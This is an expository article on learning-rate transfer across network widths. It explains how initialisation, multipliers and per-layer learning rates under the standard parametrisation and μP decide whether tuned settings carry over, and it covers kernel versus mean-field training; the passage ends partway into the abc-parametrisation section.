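# Learning-rate transfer across network widths: how initialisation and parametrisation decide whether tuned settings carry over

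## Width, initialisation and what it means for a learning rate to transfer

Learning-rate transfer means that the best learning rate for a small neural network is also close to the best one for a wider version of the same network. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights, and it is perhaps the most important setting that engineers have to find by trial. They train the network several times with different values and keep the one that works best. Doing this on a large language model costs too much, so they would like to find the best value on a small version and reuse it. With the usual way of setting up a network, that value often doesn't carry over. Whether it does depends on how the random initial weights, certain fixed multipliers and each layer's learning rate change with the network's width.

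### Layers and width

A network with three weight matrices is enough to show the problem. The input x, a list of numbers, passes through them in turn:

h₁ = φ(W₁x),  h₂ = φ(W₂h₁),  output = W₃h₂

Here φ is a simple function applied to each number separately, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of h₁ and h₂ are the network's activations, one for each hidden unit. The width n is the number of units in a hidden layer. In *Tensor Programs V*, the paper that made learning-rate transfer a practical method, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a network of this shape, with an added trainable constant (a bias) for each hidden unit, to classify the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers and there are 10 classes, and both figures stay the same as the network gets wider.

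The three matrices therefore grow differently. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) calls W₁ the embedding layer, which maps a fixed-size input to width n; W₂ a hidden layer, from width n to width n; and W₃ the readout layer, from width n to a fixed-size output. If n goes from 256 to 8,192, the range that Yang and colleagues tried, the embedding and readout layers get 32 times as many weights and the hidden layer 1,024 times as many. The fan-in of a matrix matters more for the learning rate than its number of weights. The fan-in is the number of inputs, and so the number of terms that each output adds up; the fan-out is the number of outputs. The embedding layer has a fan-in of 3,072 at any width, while the other two layers have a fan-in of n.

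In a Transformer, the width is the length of the vector that represents each token (a word or a piece of one). Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the architecture in *Attention Is All You Need*, where they set this length to 512 and called it d_model. The embedding layer is a table that holds one such vector for each of the roughly 37,000 tokens in their vocabulary, and the readout layer turns the final vector into one score per token. The matrices in between are hidden layers. Some serve attention, which moves information between tokens, and others process each token's vector separately, through an inner layer of 2,048 units. Several dimensions could therefore count as width. Yang and colleagues count all of them, and treat only vocabulary size and text length as fixed. For comparison, the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters has a d_model of 4,096.

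### Training and the learning-rate sweep

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples and works out the gradient g of every weight, meaning how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then moves each weight against its gradient, with η as the learning rate:

w ← w − η · g

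Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed a rule that has since become common for Transformers:

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

In this rule m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares (both corrected for the first few steps), and ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ by default. If every gradient becomes 100 times larger, m and √v both grow by a factor of 100 and their ratio does not change. Kingma and Ba note that this ratio is usually between about −1 and 1, so one step moves a weight by roughly η at most, whatever the size of the gradient. Gradients change size as a network widens, so SGD's steps change size too, while Adam's hardly change, at least until the gradients become so small that ε is no longer negligible beside them.

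To find a good η, engineers run a learning-rate sweep, training the same network from scratch at a series of learning rates and plotting the final loss against the logarithm of η. The curve is roughly a valley. On the left, the steps are too small and the network has learned little by the end of training. On the right, they are too large and the weights overshoot, and at still higher rates the loss diverges. The axis is logarithmic because the ratios between learning rates matter more than the differences. For one translation model, Yang and colleagues used a grid of twelve learning rates from 0.00018 to 0.0012, each about 19% above the last. When they knew less about where the valley was, as with a small version of GPT-3, they searched from 0.0001 to 0.1. Transfer means that when sweeps at several widths are plotted on the same axes, their curves have their lowest points at the same η.

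A twelve-point sweep takes twelve training runs, which is tolerable for a small network but out of the question for the largest ones. In December 2026 Our World in Data, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, gave the highest estimate of training computation for any model as about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the same group's data and puts the most expensive runs at hundreds of millions of dollars each. Microsoft's *µTransfer*, a plain-language account of Yang and colleagues' work, describes such networks as "too expensive to train more than once". The alternative is to sweep a small proxy model and use its settings for the large target model without tuning the target.

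### Why wider layers start from smaller weights

One part of the scaling problem has an old solution, which concerns the state of the network before training begins. Take a single unit that adds up n inputs, each multiplied by its own weight:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Let the weights wᵢ be independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². Each term wᵢxᵢ in the sum y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ then has mean zero and variance σ²xᵢ². Variances of independent terms add, so the variance of y is nσ² times the mean of the squared inputs. If the inputs and y should both have size about 1, the initial variance σ² must be 1/n, or in general 1/fan-in, which is a standard deviation of 1/√n.

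For example, suppose an output is the sum of 10,000 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a random weight with standard deviation 0.01. Each term has a size of about 0.01 and a variance of 0.0001. The 10,000 variances add up to 1, so the output has a size of about 1. If all the terms had the same sign, the output would be nearer 100, but positive and negative terms cancel almost completely. With a million inputs and the same standard deviation, the output grows to about 10.

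He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, did this calculation for ReLU networks. ReLU sets half of the values to zero, which halves the mean square, so the right weight variance becomes 2/fan-in. They objected to the common practice of using a standard deviation of 0.01 in every layer regardless of fan-in. They calculated that, in one image network with ten convolutional layers, this left the gradient at the second layer about 17,000 times too small. Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under µP*, credits the idea to Radford Neal's earlier work on Bayesian neural networks. Vaswani and colleagues used the same arithmetic in attention, where the dot product of two random vectors of length 64 has variance 64. They divide it by √64 = 8 to bring the variance back to 1. Token embeddings are an exception, because the input is a single 1 among zeros, so there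 is no sum to control and the variance can stay constant.

All of this assumes that the weights are independent of the inputs, as they are at random initialisation. The first training step ends this independence because the update is computed from the data, so the terms may no longer cancel.

Statements like these are easier to make in a notation that ignores constants. A quantity is Θ(n) if, for all large enough n, it lies between two fixed positive multiples of n. For example, 3n + 50 is Θ(n) because it lies between 3n and 4n once n reaches 50. A sum of n terms of size 1 is typically Θ(√n) if each term is independently and equally likely to be positive or negative, and Θ(n) if all the terms have the same sign. A Θ(1) quantity neither grows towards infinity nor shrinks towards zero as the network widens. When researchers say that a layer's activations are Θ(1), they mean the typical size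 of one entry. A quantity that stays near 0.001 and one that stays near 1,000 are both Θ(1), so theory alone cannot supply a learning rate.

### Parametrisation and transfer

A parametrisation divides the work between theory and tuning. Everett and colleagues write each setting that depends on width as

setting = constant × (width)^exponent

A parametrisation sets each layer's initial weight variance, learning rate and multiplier as a constant times a power of the width. The exponents come from theory, and the constants come from a sweep on a small model. A multiplier is a fixed number that scales the layer's output and is not trained. The standard parametrisation, the default in common software, uses an initial variance of 1/fan-in, no multipliers, and the same learning rate for every layer and width. Vaswani and colleagues departed from this slightly in the original Transformer by making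 the learning rate proportional to d_model^(−0.5), so doubling the width divided it by about 1.4. The maximal update parametrisation (μP) uses a different set of exponents, chosen so that every layer's activations change by Θ(1) during training.

Strictly, a parametrisation only specifies how settings change with width. As Yang and colleagues explain, it requires the initial variance to halve when the fan-in doubles, but not to equal 1/fan-in. Two parametrisations can therefore agree at one width and differ at every other.

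Doubling the multiplier and halving the initial weights leaves the untrained network's output unchanged, but it changes how the network trains. Call the multiplier A, so that the layer's effective weight is A·w. The gradient of w then contains a factor A, and under SGD with learning rate η the effective weight moves by an amount proportional to A²η. Adam cancels the factor in the gradient, so the movement is proportional to Aη. To double A without affecting the initial output or the training, one has to halve the initial weights and divide the learning rate by 4 under SGD, or by 2 under Adam. Published tables for the same parametrisation can look quite different for this reason alone.

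When learning-rate transfer works, the best value of the constant η₀, the base learning rate, stays about the same across widths, although the learning rate the optimiser uses may change a great deal. Suppose the rule for some layer at width n is η = η₀ × 256/n, and a sweep at width 256 finds that η₀ = 0.001 is best. With the same η₀, the layer trains at a learning rate of about 0.00003 at width 8,192. Transfer means that a sweep at width 8,192 would again find the best η₀ near 0.001.

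Hayou defines transfer exactly, using ηₙ for the base learning rate that gives the lowest training loss at width n after a fixed number of training steps. The learning rate transfers if ηₙ converges to a finite constant greater than zero as n goes to infinity. (The convergence is in probability, because ηₙ depends on the random initial weights.) A limit of zero is excluded because nothing trains at a learning rate of zero, and any value copied from a small network would be too large for a wide enough one. Yang and colleagues define transfer similarly for any group of settings together. They also judge by training loss, which excludes the effects of measures against overfitting such as weight decay. Both definitions concern a limit, but Hayou points out that for practical use ηₙ must already be close to its final value at a width of around 1,000.

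Yang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a problem that contains no network. Let x₁, …, xₙ be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and look for the scale c that minimises the average value of

f( c · (x₁ + … + xₙ) )

where f is some bounded, continuous function. The random numbers stand for the initial weights, c for a setting such as the learning rate, and f for the loss after training. The sum has a typical size of √n, so write c = α/√n. By the central limit theorem, the quantity inside f then approaches a normal distribution with standard deviation α, in which n no longer appears. The best α therefore settles down as n grows, and the best c for N terms is about √(n/N) times the best c for n terms.

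Suppose, for example, that f is lowest on average when the scaled sum has a standard deviation of 2. The best constant then depends on how one chooses to write c:

| How c is written | Best α at n = 100 | Best α at n = 10,000 | Best α at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = α | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| c = α/√n | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| c = α/n | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

Only the middle row satisfies the definition of transfer. Someone who tunes c directly at n = 100 and copies the best value, 0.2, to n = 10,000 gets a sum of size 20 instead of the optimal 2.

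Real networks have many settings, so Yang and colleagues extend the example to more than one. Suppose c is replaced by c₁ + c₂, with c₁ correctly scaled as α₁/√n but c₂ fixed at 0.1. With the same f, the best α₁ is 1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000 the sum should be 0.02, so c₁ has to be −0.08 and the best α₁ is −8. The best α₁ changes even though c₁ has the correct exponent, because c₁ has to compensate for the unscaled c₂. In the same way, a learning rate with the correct exponent can still fail to transfer if the initial variances, the multipliers or the learning rates of other layers have the wrong exponents.

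## Why the best learning rate moves when a standard network is widened

In the standard parametrisation, the best learning rate gets smaller as the network gets wider. Each output of a layer is a sum of n terms, where n is the network's width. Before training, most of these terms cancel, so the sum grows only like √n. A training step changes the sum by an amount that grows like n, because the terms of the change mostly have the same sign. The same learning rate therefore changes the outputs of a wide network more than those of a narrow one.

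### Sums that stop cancelling

The unit with 10,000 inputs and random weights of size 0.01 outputs about 1 instead of 100 only because its positive and negative terms mostly cancel.

Training undoes some of this cancellation. In the sum y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the gradient of the weight wᵢ is g·xᵢ, where g is the rate at which the loss rises as y increases. A step of SGD adds −ηg·xᵢ to wᵢ, so each weight changes in proportion to its own input. When the same example passes through the unit again, the output changes by

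−ηg · (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

Squares are never negative, so the sum in brackets is about n when the inputs have size 1.

Suppose a step shifts each of the 10,000 weights by 0.0001, or 1% of its initial size, with the same sign as its input. The output changes by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, as much as the initial weights produce together. With a million inputs, the initial weights have size 0.001 and still produce an output of about 1, but a shift of 0.0001 per weight now changes the output by 100. Adam takes steps like this because it moves each weight by roughly η and mostly keeps the sign of the gradient.

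The next example usually differs from the last one, so the sum contains products of two examples' inputs instead of squares. The sum still grows like n unless these products average out to zero, which *Tensor Programs V* treats as a rare exception. Even a small nonzero average outweighs the random part of the sum if the layer is wide enough. If n terms of size 1 have an average of 0.1, the average contributes 0.1n and the random part contributes about √n. At n = 100 both contributions are about 10, but at n = 10,000 they are about 1,000 and 100.

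### One training step at two widths

Yang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a very small network. It has one input, one output, n hidden units and no function φ:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) · x

The first-layer weights uᵢ have a fan-in of 1, so they start with variance 1. The second-layer weights vᵢ have a fan-in of n and start with variance 1/n.

To put numbers into the example, let the input and the target both be 1, let the loss be ½(f − 1)², and suppose that the initial output happens to be exactly 0. (It would usually be a random number of size about 1, which makes the arithmetic longer but leads to the same conclusion.) The error f − 1 is then −1, and one SGD step gives

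vᵢ ← vᵢ + ηuᵢ,  uᵢ ← uᵢ + ηvᵢ

Multiplying out the new weights gives the new output. The terms that contain v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ vanish, since this sum is 0, and what remains is

η(u₁² + … + uₙ²) + η(v₁² + … + vₙ²) ≈ ηn + η

With η = 0.01, the output after one step is about 2.6 at width 256 and about 41 at width 4,096. The learning rate that would hit the target exactly is 1/(n + 1), or 0.0039 at width 256 and 0.00024 at width 4,096. Someone who tunes the narrow network and copies 0.0039 to the wide one gets an output of about 16 after one step. The error is now 15 times its initial size, so the next step is also 15 times as large and takes the output to about −222.

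Making the learning rate proportional to 1/n prevents this. At η = 1/n the output lands close to 1 at both widths, but the two layers contribute very unequally:

| After one step with η = 1/n | Width 256 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.004 | 1.0002 |
| Typical change in a second-layer weight, relative to its initial size | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Typical change in a first-layer weight, relative to its initial size | 0.024% | 0.0004% |

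The first layer hardly moves in either network, and moves about 1/64 as much in the wide one as in the narrow one. The second layer does nearly all the learning, using hidden units that barely change from their random initialisation. Researchers call this the kernel regime. For a step to change the first-layer weights by a tenth of their initial size, the learning rate would have to be about 1.6 at width 256 and 6.4 at width 4,096. The first layer would therefore need a higher learning rate as width grows, while the second layer needs a lower one.

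The hidden layers of a deeper network need a different rate again. Under SGD, the gradient at the last hidden layer has size 1/√n because it passes through readout weights of that size. A step therefore changes each hidden weight by about η/√n, and n aligned changes add up to η√n. To keep the change in the activations at Θ(1), η has to fall like 1/√n. Adam's updates don't depend on the size of the gradient, so n aligned changes of size η add up to ηn, and η has to fall like 1/n.

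Doing this for each layer separately, with standard initial weights, gives the learning rates at which that layer's own update has a Θ(1) effect:

| Layer | Terms in each sum | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | fixed number | √n | constant |
| Hidden | n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Readout | n | 1/n | 1/n |

No single learning rate satisfies all three rows for either optimiser. The conflict is easiest to see in a Transformer. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that the embedding layer does not sum across the width, so its learning rate need not fall as the network widens. The same is true of the trainable weights in LayerNorm, a step that rescales each vector to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by its own weight.

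### The sweeps of 2022

Yang and colleagues showed the shift in two kinds of network. One was the small CIFAR-10 classifier, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two hidden layers. They trained it with SGD in the standard parametrisation for 20 passes through the data at each of several widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate moved by roughly a factor of ten over this range. At the best rate for the narrowest network, the widest one performed very badly or diverged.

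The other network was a Transformer trained with Adam on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, at widths up to 8,192. Here too, the best learning rate changed considerably with width, and wider networks did not always reach a lower loss. With one small learning rate, extra width helped at first but stopped helping at width 2,048. With a larger rate, the loss got worse as the network widened. Retuning the learning rate did not fully fix this, since the network of width 8,192 still did worse at its best single rate than a network of the same width in μP. One would expect this if a rate low enough for some layers is too low for others.

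To see which parts of the Transformer moved too fast, Yang and colleagues recorded how far three quantities had moved from their initial values during the first four Adam steps:

- The logits, which are the scores that the readout layer gives to each possible next token, changed more in wider networks.
- The attention logits, which decide how much one token takes from another, also changed more in wider networks.
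- The word embeddings changed by about the same amount at every width.

Attention logits are a separate case of lost cancellation. Each logit is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. The original Transformer divides it by the square root of the vectors' dimension, which is the right scaling only if the two vectors are unrelated. But queries and keys are computed from the same activations, and training makes them correlated. Their dot product then grows in proportion to the dimension, so the logits still grow after the division.

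This growth made some of the Transformers of width 8,192 diverge partway through training. Yang and colleagues rescaled the settings of one of them so that a network of width 256 would behave in the same way. The small network also diverged, just after its attention logits blew up, and the team later confirmed the same cause in the large network. Since the failure also occurred at width 256 with rescaled settings, size alone did not cause it.

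### The best rate falls more slowly than predicted

In practice, the best learning rate under SGD usually falls more slowly than 1/n, even though the arithmetic so far predicts that the readout layer will then blow up. In the CIFAR-10 sweeps, the best learning rate fell by a factor of ten as the width grew by a factor of 32. That is between the factor of about 5.7 expected from a 1/√n rule and the factor of 32 expected from a 1/n rule.

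*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) reports the same discrepancy in deeper MLPs and GPT-style language models, where the best rate often fell roughly like 1/√n. It also plots the learning rates published for the GPT-3 family against d_model and gets an exponent of about −0.65. This is only suggestive, since the larger GPT-3 models also had more layers and larger batches. The original Transformer's rule has a similar exponent of −0.5.

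Networks in the standard parametrisation train stably and clearly learn useful internal features, which is hard to reconcile with the theory of very wide networks. In that theory, hidden activations should barely change during training at learning rates proportional to 1/n, where n is the width, and outputs should diverge at higher rates. A plausible reason for the mismatch, given in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), is that real networks have a finite width and engineers train them with larger steps than the theory's cautious stability conditions allow.

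Haas and colleagues tested two more specific versions of the finite-width explanation. Everett and colleagues had suggested one of them, that updates might lose their alignment with the inputs over a long training run. If the aligned sums went back to growing like √n, this would explain the missing factor of √n. In a GPT trained with Adam, however, the alignment hardly depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches.

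The other explanation was the "catapult" effect. In a network of finite width, a learning rate that is slightly too high can make the loss rise for a few steps and push the weights into a region where the loss surface curves less steeply and the same rate is stable. Haas and colleagues analysed this effect in a two-layer linear network with squared error, the same kind of network as in the one-step example. In the standard parametrisation, a rate that falls more slowly than 1/n generally makes both the error and the curvature grow from the start, so the catapult effect does not stabilise training. In their simulations, the highest stable rate fell like 1/n.

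### Why cross-entropy tolerates runaway outputs

Their own explanation is the loss function. The linear example used squared error, whereas classifiers and language models normally use cross-entropy. Cross-entropy first applies the softmax function, which turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …)

The loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. What matters for stability is the gradient with respect to the logits, because every weight's gradient contains it as a factor. With y as the target (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), it is

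squared error: f − y  cross-entropy: p − y

The squared-error gradient grows with the output and has no upper limit, while the cross-entropy gradient stays between −1 and 1 however large the logits become.

The small linear network behaves differently if its output f is treated as the logit of a yes-or-no question, so that the predicted probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + exp(−f)). Suppose the width is 4,096, the learning rate is the 0.0039 copied from width 256, and the correct answer is "yes". The initial output of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, so the gradient is −0.5 and the first step takes the output to about 8. The probability of "yes" is now 0.9997 and the gradient is almost zero, so a second step on the same example changes the output by only about 0.006. If the next label were "no", the gradient would be close to 1 and the output would fall by about 16, to −8. These swings are large,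 but one does not make the next larger, whereas under squared error the second step moved the output by 238.

The readout layer therefore no longer sets the limit on the learning rate. In a network with hidden layers, they set it instead, and under SGD they tolerate rates up to about 1/√n. Haas and colleagues turned this into a theorem about networks with at least two hidden layers, trained by SGD for a fixed number of steps as the width goes to infinity. For a learning rate proportional to n^(−α), cross-entropy gives three regimes:

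| Learning rate | Logits | Hidden activations | Learning in the hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α ≥ 1 | bounded | bounded | vanishes as the network widens |
| ½ ≤ α < 1 | grow like n^(1−α) | bounded | shrinks like n^(½−α), so it is Θ(1) at α = ½ |
| α < ½ | diverge | diverge | unstable |

Haas and colleagues call the range ½ ≤ α < 1 controlled divergence. At its lower edge, α = ½, making a network 16 times wider means dividing the learning rate by 4, and the logits become about 4 times larger. As width grows, the predictions approach certainty, and a wide enough network memorises a training example after a single step. Haas and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why standard networks are often overconfident.

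Under squared error, controlled divergence does not exist. Below α = 1, large outputs produce large gradients, which enlarge the activations and then the outputs again. Cross-entropy has a similar feedback loop below α = ½, but it starts in the hidden layers. (For that last range the argument is heuristic.)

The theorem determines which learning rates are stable, but not which one is best. Haas and colleagues expect α = ½ to be best in deep networks, because it is the only stable choice at which the hidden layers keep learning at any width. Experiments are needed to test this.

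### Tests on image classifiers and GPTs

Haas and colleagues trained MLPs of various depths, up to a width of 16,384, for a single pass through the data. With SGD and squared error on MNIST, both the best and the highest stable learning rate fell like 1/n, as predicted. The loss did not improve with width, as one would expect if the wide networks stopped learning features. With cross-entropy, the learning rate for networks of eight or more layers fell like 1/√n on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

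They also measured the effect of each layer's update in a three-layer network with η proportional to 1/√n. The hidden layer's effect was the same at every width, the embedding layer's shrank like 1/n, and the output grew like √n. All three trends already held accurately at a width of about 512, so the theory does not require extremely wide networks.

Haas and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by varying the loss function. When they applied a softmax and then squared error on an artificial classification task, the best learning rate still fell like 1/n, so the softmax does not help simply by keeping the output bounded. With that combination, the gradient vanishes once the logits diverge, even if the prediction is wrong, and the network can no longer correct its mistakes. Cross-entropy keeps the gradient bounded without making it vanish when the prediction is wrong. When they instead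 applied LayerNorm to the logits before the squared error, an eight-layer MLP could again learn at rates proportional to 1/√n.

The explanation also implies that the choice of loss should matter much less in μP, because μP keeps the outputs from growing with width. This held for eight-layer MLPs trained with SGD, where cross-entropy was far better than squared error in the standard parametrisation but slightly worse in μP.

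The GPT experiments used models with six Transformer blocks and widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096, which gave them 30 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 1.4 billion tokens. With SGD, the best learning rate and the highest stable one both fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the width. Clipping large gradients allowed higher learning rates overall but left the exponent unchanged.

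The explanation is less complete for Adam, the usual optimiser for Transformers. With Adam, hidden layers already need a rate proportional to 1/n, whatever the loss function, so controlled divergence alone cannot produce a 1/√n rule. The GPTs still followed roughly 1/√n. Haas and colleagues attribute this to the trainable LayerNorm weights, which, like the embeddings, learn too slowly if the rate falls with width. When they froze these weights at their initial values, the exponent moved from about −½ towards −1. This supports their account, but they could do only one run per setting. The models also needed a further LayerNorm on the queries and keys, which limits the attention logits. Without it, the highest stable rate fell even faster than 1/n, and the team could not test whether this continued in larger models.

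The size of the shift also depends on depth. MLPs with only a few layers often tolerated higher rates than predicted, because training could recover from a blow-up in one or two hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, the best rate for a three-layer MLP stayed about the same over many widths and began to fall only at width 16,384. In the 2022 sweeps, however, the best rate for a network of the same depth had moved by a factor of ten by width 8,192. The difference may arise because Yang and colleagues made 20 passes through the data and Haas and colleagues only one, but neither team tested this.

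Linear networks, which have no φ, are an exception in the other direction. Hayou proved that the learning rate does not transfer for them in the standard parametrisation. Haas and colleagues found in experiments that the best rate for linear networks fell roughly as 1/n even with cross-entropy, although much higher rates were stable. A linear network can represent only linear functions however its hidden layers change, so it has little to gain from larger steps. Results about the exponent in linear networks may therefore not apply to ordinary ones.

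A 1/√n learning rate can work well, but it does not resolve the conflict between layers, because the effect of the embedding layer's own update still shrinks as the network widens. Haas and colleagues built a task where this hurts performance. Each example had 100 numbers, but only the first two determined the label, so the first layer had to learn to pick them out. Three-layer networks trained with SGD and cross-entropy generalised worse as they got wider. Two-layer networks have no hidden matrix that could blow up, so they can use a constant learning rate, and they still generalised well as they widened. For this reason, Haas and colleagues still recommend giving each layer its own learning rate.

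## How initialisation and parametrisation shape what a wide network learns

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the same data in many ways. Its inductive bias is its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others. The scaling choices that limit the learning rate also affect this bias, because they determine how much the hidden units change during training.

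A model with two inputs is enough to see the effect. Let its output be c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, and let the only training example have the inputs (2, 1) and the target 2. Every pair of coefficients with 2c₁ + c₂ = 2 fits this example perfectly. Now write each coefficient as a difference of two squares, cᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ², start all four weights at the same value s, and train by gradient descent on the squared error with very small steps. The coefficients then follow

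cᵢ = s² · (exp(kxᵢ) − exp(−kxᵢ))

where k starts at 0 and grows until the example fits.

| Initial size s of the weights | Final c₁ | Final c₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 |

With a large s, k stays small, the exponentials are almost straight lines, and the coefficients are nearly proportional to the inputs. With a small s, k has to become large, and the exponentials make the coefficient of the larger input much greater than the other. For a new input (0, 1), the first model predicts 0.4 and the last one 0.01, although both fit the training example.

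*Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) finds that larger models of this kind generalise better with smaller initial weights when only a few of the inputs matter. But if the true coefficients were 0.8 and 0.4, the large initial weights would give the right answer.

### Training with a fixed kernel

Wide networks can behave like the first row of that table. Take one hidden layer of n units, a single number x as input, and a multiplier A on the output:

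f(x) = A · (v₁φ(u₁x) + … + vₙφ(uₙx))

Let all the weights start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum has a size of about √n, so A = 1/√n gives an initial output of Θ(1). An SGD step on a training example x₀ makes these changes:

change in vᵢ = −ηg · A · φ(uᵢx₀)

change in uᵢ = −ηg · A · vᵢ · φ′(uᵢx₀) · x₀

Here g is the rate at which the loss rises with the output, and φ′ is the slope of φ. If η doesn't depend on width, each weight moves by about 1/√n, which is 1% of its initial size when n is 10,000.

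The output still changes by Θ(1). Each weight acts on the output through the factor A, so its small move contributes about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, and the contributions of the 2n weights mostly have the same sign. For any input x, they add up to

change in f(x) ≈ −ηg · K(x, x₀)

K(x, x₀) = average over all units of [ φ(uᵢx)φ(uᵢx₀) + vᵢ² φ′(uᵢx)φ′(uᵢx₀) x x₀ ]

This approximation leaves out products of two weight changes. Each product has size 1/n and is multiplied by 1/√n, so n of them add up to at most 1/√n, which vanishes as the network widens. The output is therefore linear in the weights over the short distance they move.

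K is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Here it describes how a training step on x₀ changes the output for x. K averages over many units that barely move, so it settles at a fixed value and stays there throughout training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved this for fully connected networks of any depth, in the limit of infinite width and very small steps. Their limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the function φ and the initial variance.

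Training with squared error then becomes regression with a fixed kernel. The error splits into components, and each shrinks like exp(−λt) at its own constant rate λ. If all the rates are positive, the network eventually fits the training data perfectly. Jacot and colleagues proved that the rates are positive for inputs of unit length and any φ that isn't a polynomial, provided the network has at least one hidden layer.

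In the kernel regime, a network's inductive bias follows from its linearity in the weights. Gradient descent on a linear model with squared error ends at the solution closest to the starting weights, so the network fits the data with the smallest possible change to its random initialisation.

Jacot and colleagues point out that the lower layers of a network still contribute to learning in the kernel limit, because the change in each activation shrinks with width but the collective effect of all the changes does not. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) likewise argues for narrowing the common claim that networks learn no features in this limit.

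In the kernel limit, pretraining a network does not help when the network is reused for a new task. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced μP, studied the product of a hidden unit's activations on two inputs, averaged over all hidden units. A linear classifier trained on the features depends on them only through these averages. Training does not change the averages in the kernel limit, so pretrained features give the classifier no advantage over random ones. Yang and Hu proved that pretraining also gives no advantage if the whole network is then trained on the new task.

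### The mean-field scaling

The features do move if the multiplier is A = 1/n and the learning rate is ηn. The factor n in the learning rate cancels the 1/n in the multiplier, so each weight changes by Θ(1), and so does each hidden activation. The change in the output is a sum of n contributions of size 1/n, so it is also Θ(1). Products of two weight changes no longer vanish, because there are n of them, each Θ(1), and their sum multiplied by 1/n is Θ(1). The kernel therefore changes as the network trains.

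Researchers call this the mean-field scaling, after a method in physics that replaces the separate influences of many particles with their average. The output is an average over the hidden units, so in a very wide network only the distribution of their weights matters. At initialisation the output is close to zero, about 1/√n in size.

Without φ, the infinitely wide network is simple enough to calculate by hand. Yang and Hu showed that, for one input and one output, it behaves exactly like a network with two hidden units, whose first-layer weights start at 0 and 1 and whose readout weights start at 1 and 0. For the input 1, the kernel is the sum of the four squared weights, so it starts at 2. When the network learns the target 1 in very small steps, the kernel rises to about 2.8. Under the 1/√n multiplier, it would stay at 2.

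### Freezing the features at any width

The two scalings differ in how large the network's output is relative to how far its weights move. Multiplying a mean-field network's output by √n and dividing its learning rate by n turns it into the earlier kernel network. This suggests that the output scale causes the kernel regime and that increasing width is only one way to raise that scale.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, proved that almost any smooth model can enter this regime, which they call lazy training. They start with a model whose initial output is zero, multiply its output by a number α, and divide the loss by α². The original model then only needs to output 1/α for the scaled output to be 1. Over a fixed training time, the weights move by an amount proportional to 1/α, and the scaled output stays within about 1/α of what a linear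 model would give.

The network with two hidden units shows it at a width of 2. Suppose its scaled output again has to go from 0 to 1:

| Output multiplier α | Hidden activations after training (0 and 1 before) | Final kernel relative to its initial value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 and 1.00 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 0.46 and 1.10 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 2.13 and 2.35 | 10.05 |

At α = 10, the network learns to fit the same target from the same input, but its features barely change. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, likewise shows that one finite network can train in either way, depending on its output scale.

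Chizat and colleagues tested how this affects generalisation. In one experiment, a "student" network with one hidden layer learned to imitate a "teacher" with three hidden units, on inputs of 100 numbers. With a multiplier of 1/√n, the student's error on new inputs was high and grew with width, whereas with 1/n it stayed close to zero in wide networks. This task favours networks whose features can change during training, because their hidden units can learn the teacher's three directions.

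They also trained convolutional image networks on CIFAR-10. In one called VGG-11, accuracy fell considerably and then levelled off as they raised α from 1 to 10 million. A widened VGG-11 reached a test accuracy of 89.7% with ordinary training and 61.7% with lazy training. For a widened ResNet, another standard image network, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%.

The lazy networks also did badly on their own training data, with accuracies of 61.0% and 55.0%. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to components of the error that shrink extremely slowly, so the gap reflects slow optimisation as well as a worse inductive bias. Linear methods with other fixed features reached 82.3% and 84.2% on the same dataset. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from the particular features these networks started with, and less from keeping features fixed.

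### One family of parametrisations

Yang and Hu put all these scalings into one family, the abc-parametrisations. Each layer l has a multiplier of n^(−a_l) and an initial variance of n^(−2b_l), and all layers share the SGD learning rate ηn^(−c), where η does not depend on the width n.

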